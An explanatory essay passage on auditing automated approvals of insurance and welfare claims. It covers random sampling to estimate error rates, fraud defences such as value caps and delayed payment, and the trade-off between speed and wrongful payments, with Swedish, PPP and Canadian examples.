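Someone who receives money by mistake doesn't appeal, so an operator that waits for complaints will think its automatic approvals are almost perfect. Investigating suspicious cases doesn't reveal the error rate either. Eleblad (2021) reported that Försäkringskassan had finished about 29,400 control investigations that year and 53 percent led to some action. The agency had chosen which cases to investigate, so that percentage can't be applied to all payments. Only a random sample of approvals can show how common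 errors are overall.

Suppose an insurer's software approves 60,000 requests a year. The insurer's reviewers check a random sample of 400 and find that 12, or 3 percent, did not meet the criteria. The true rate among all 60,000 could be somewhat higher or lower, because the sample may by chance include more or fewer wrongful approvals than is typical. The table gives the 95 percent confidence range, calculated with a standard formula.

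| Approvals sampled | Errors found | Range of the true rate | Wrongful approvals in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% | 1,000 to 3,100 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 2.3% to 4.0% | 1,400 to 2,400 |
| 400 | 0 | 0% to 1.0% | 0 to 570 |

Checking four times as many cases makes the range about half as wide. By the same formula, the true rate in the Swedish sample of 1,000 was probably between 8 and 12 percent. The insurer should also record how much money each error involved. In Sweden the share of wrong cases was five times the share of wrongly paid days, so a count of errors alone would have overstated the loss.

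An audit finds only what its reviewers can see. If a clinic invented six weeks of therapy, a physician who reads the same file will approve the request just as the software did. To detect the fraud, she has to contact the therapist or look for the bill. A reviewer of parental benefit claims has to ask the employer whether the parent was at work. Griffin and his colleagues found many suspicious loans by comparing applications with other sources, such as business registers and what the same borrowers had told another relief program.

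### Defences and what they cost honest applicants

A small random audit measures errors well but deters few people. With 400 checks among 60,000 approvals, someone who files a false claim has a 1 in 150 chance of being checked. If the claim is worth $1,000 and every check uncovers the lie, the penalty would have to exceed $149,000 for cheating to lose money on average. Checking 5 percent of approvals lowers that figure to $19,000 but requires 3,000 reviews, which would cost $150,000 at $50 each.

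Nearly everyone who goes through a random check is honest. In the example, 388 of the 400 patients met the criteria. Checking them after approval means some paperwork for them, while checking before approval also makes them wait. The insurer shouldn't pay its auditors for each error they find, because that would give them the same incentive to find fault that Medicare's WISeR pilot gives its contractors.

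Checks aimed at risky cases find more errors per hour, but they can burden some groups unfairly, as critics said of the Swedish model. They can also miss errors in cases the operator assumes are safe. *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023), a Swedish report on compensating employers for high sick-pay costs, notes that the agency considered employers with more than 15 staff low-risk and investigated them less thoroughly. It also found such employers hard to check. Unless an agency checks some of these employers at random, it can't tell whether their risk is low.

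*Value caps* limit the amount software may approve alone. With a $1,000 cap, a $1,200 request goes to a reviewer, so honest people with larger needs wait longer. The software could reduce this harm by approving $1,000 immediately and referring the remaining $200 to the reviewer, as long as that part stays open.

A cap limits the loss on each false claim but not the number of claims, and people who know the cap can file just below it. The operator could also cap the total that software approves for one applicant, bank account or address. A limit per address would have caught some of the suspicious PPP loans, but it would also send honest families in the same apartment building to a reviewer.

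An agency could also approve a request at once but pay a few days later, after checking it against other records. The wait would do little harm to a business with a month's savings, but a parent who needs the money for rent may not be able to wait. The agency could pay a first installment immediately and hold back the rest. Delaying answers would also make it harder for applicants to tell which requests only software had reviewed.

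In Canada, software can approve a visitor's eligibility, but an officer still completes the application, so even the simplest cases have to wait for an officer. Canada lets software give final approval in only a few programs, such as some electronic travel authorizations.

Operators can also pay now and reclaim later, but recovery hurts honest people who have already spent the money, as Robodebt showed. Recovering small sums can also be too expensive. Sweden's social insurance and pensions agencies leave many cases uninvestigated because the amounts fall below a limit, according to *Försäkringskassans och Pensionsmyndighetens arbete med återkrav* (2024). Someone who learns such a limit could repeatedly take amounts below it.

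### Who pays for speed

Some people accept a certain number of wrongful approvals in order to get help to people quickly. In the PPP, fintech lenders did more of their lending in areas with fewer banks, lower incomes and more minority residents, according to research quoted in Fintech Nexus' *Study Blames Fintech for Bad Data in the PPP Program*. A survey found that one in four Black-owned businesses applied through fintech lenders. Large banks made over 90 percent of their PPP loans to existing customers, so slower and more careful lending might have left many of these businesses without a loan.

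The opposing view is that someone else always pays for a wrongful approval. Sweden's social insurance minister, answering a parliamentary question about the 2020 audit, stressed that taxpayers fund the welfare system together and that only the intended recipients should be paid (Socialdepartementet's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och beivrande av fusk* (2020)). If the budget is fixed, other applicants pay. An agency with $1 million can give $1,000 grants to 1,000 families. If 30 of those grants go to people who don't qualify, 30 eligible families will get nothing.

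Griffin acknowledged to Morning Consult that there is a trade-off between quick access and abuse, but he told Congress that speed could not explain what happened in the PPP. Suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the program, although the emergency was less urgent by then. Lenders with many suspicious loans in the first two rounds made even more in the third. The government forgave over 90 percent of the suspicious loans, and by the time he testified, prosecutors had brought cases over fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

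The growth matters because the case for automatic approval depends on how many false requests arrive. In the insurance example, software approves ten invalid requests and, on the more cautious estimate, prevents 12 wrongful denials, worth $60,000. Leaving aside reviewers' time, wrongful approvals at $1,000 each could rise from ten to 60 before they canceled that gain. An operator that samples its approvals every month would notice the increase early enough to lower its cap or add checks, but one that relies on complaints might not notice until it had lost the money.

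Losses from wrongful approvals are also easier to justify if the organization that approves the requests bears them, as an insurer does. A PPP lender, by contrast, earned a fee even on loans it should not have approved. A government that hires private companies to approve claims could make them repay part of what a random audit finds they wrongly approved. But if the companies had to repay all of it and lost nothing for wrongly refusing people, they would refer more honest applicants to reviewers and refuse more of them.
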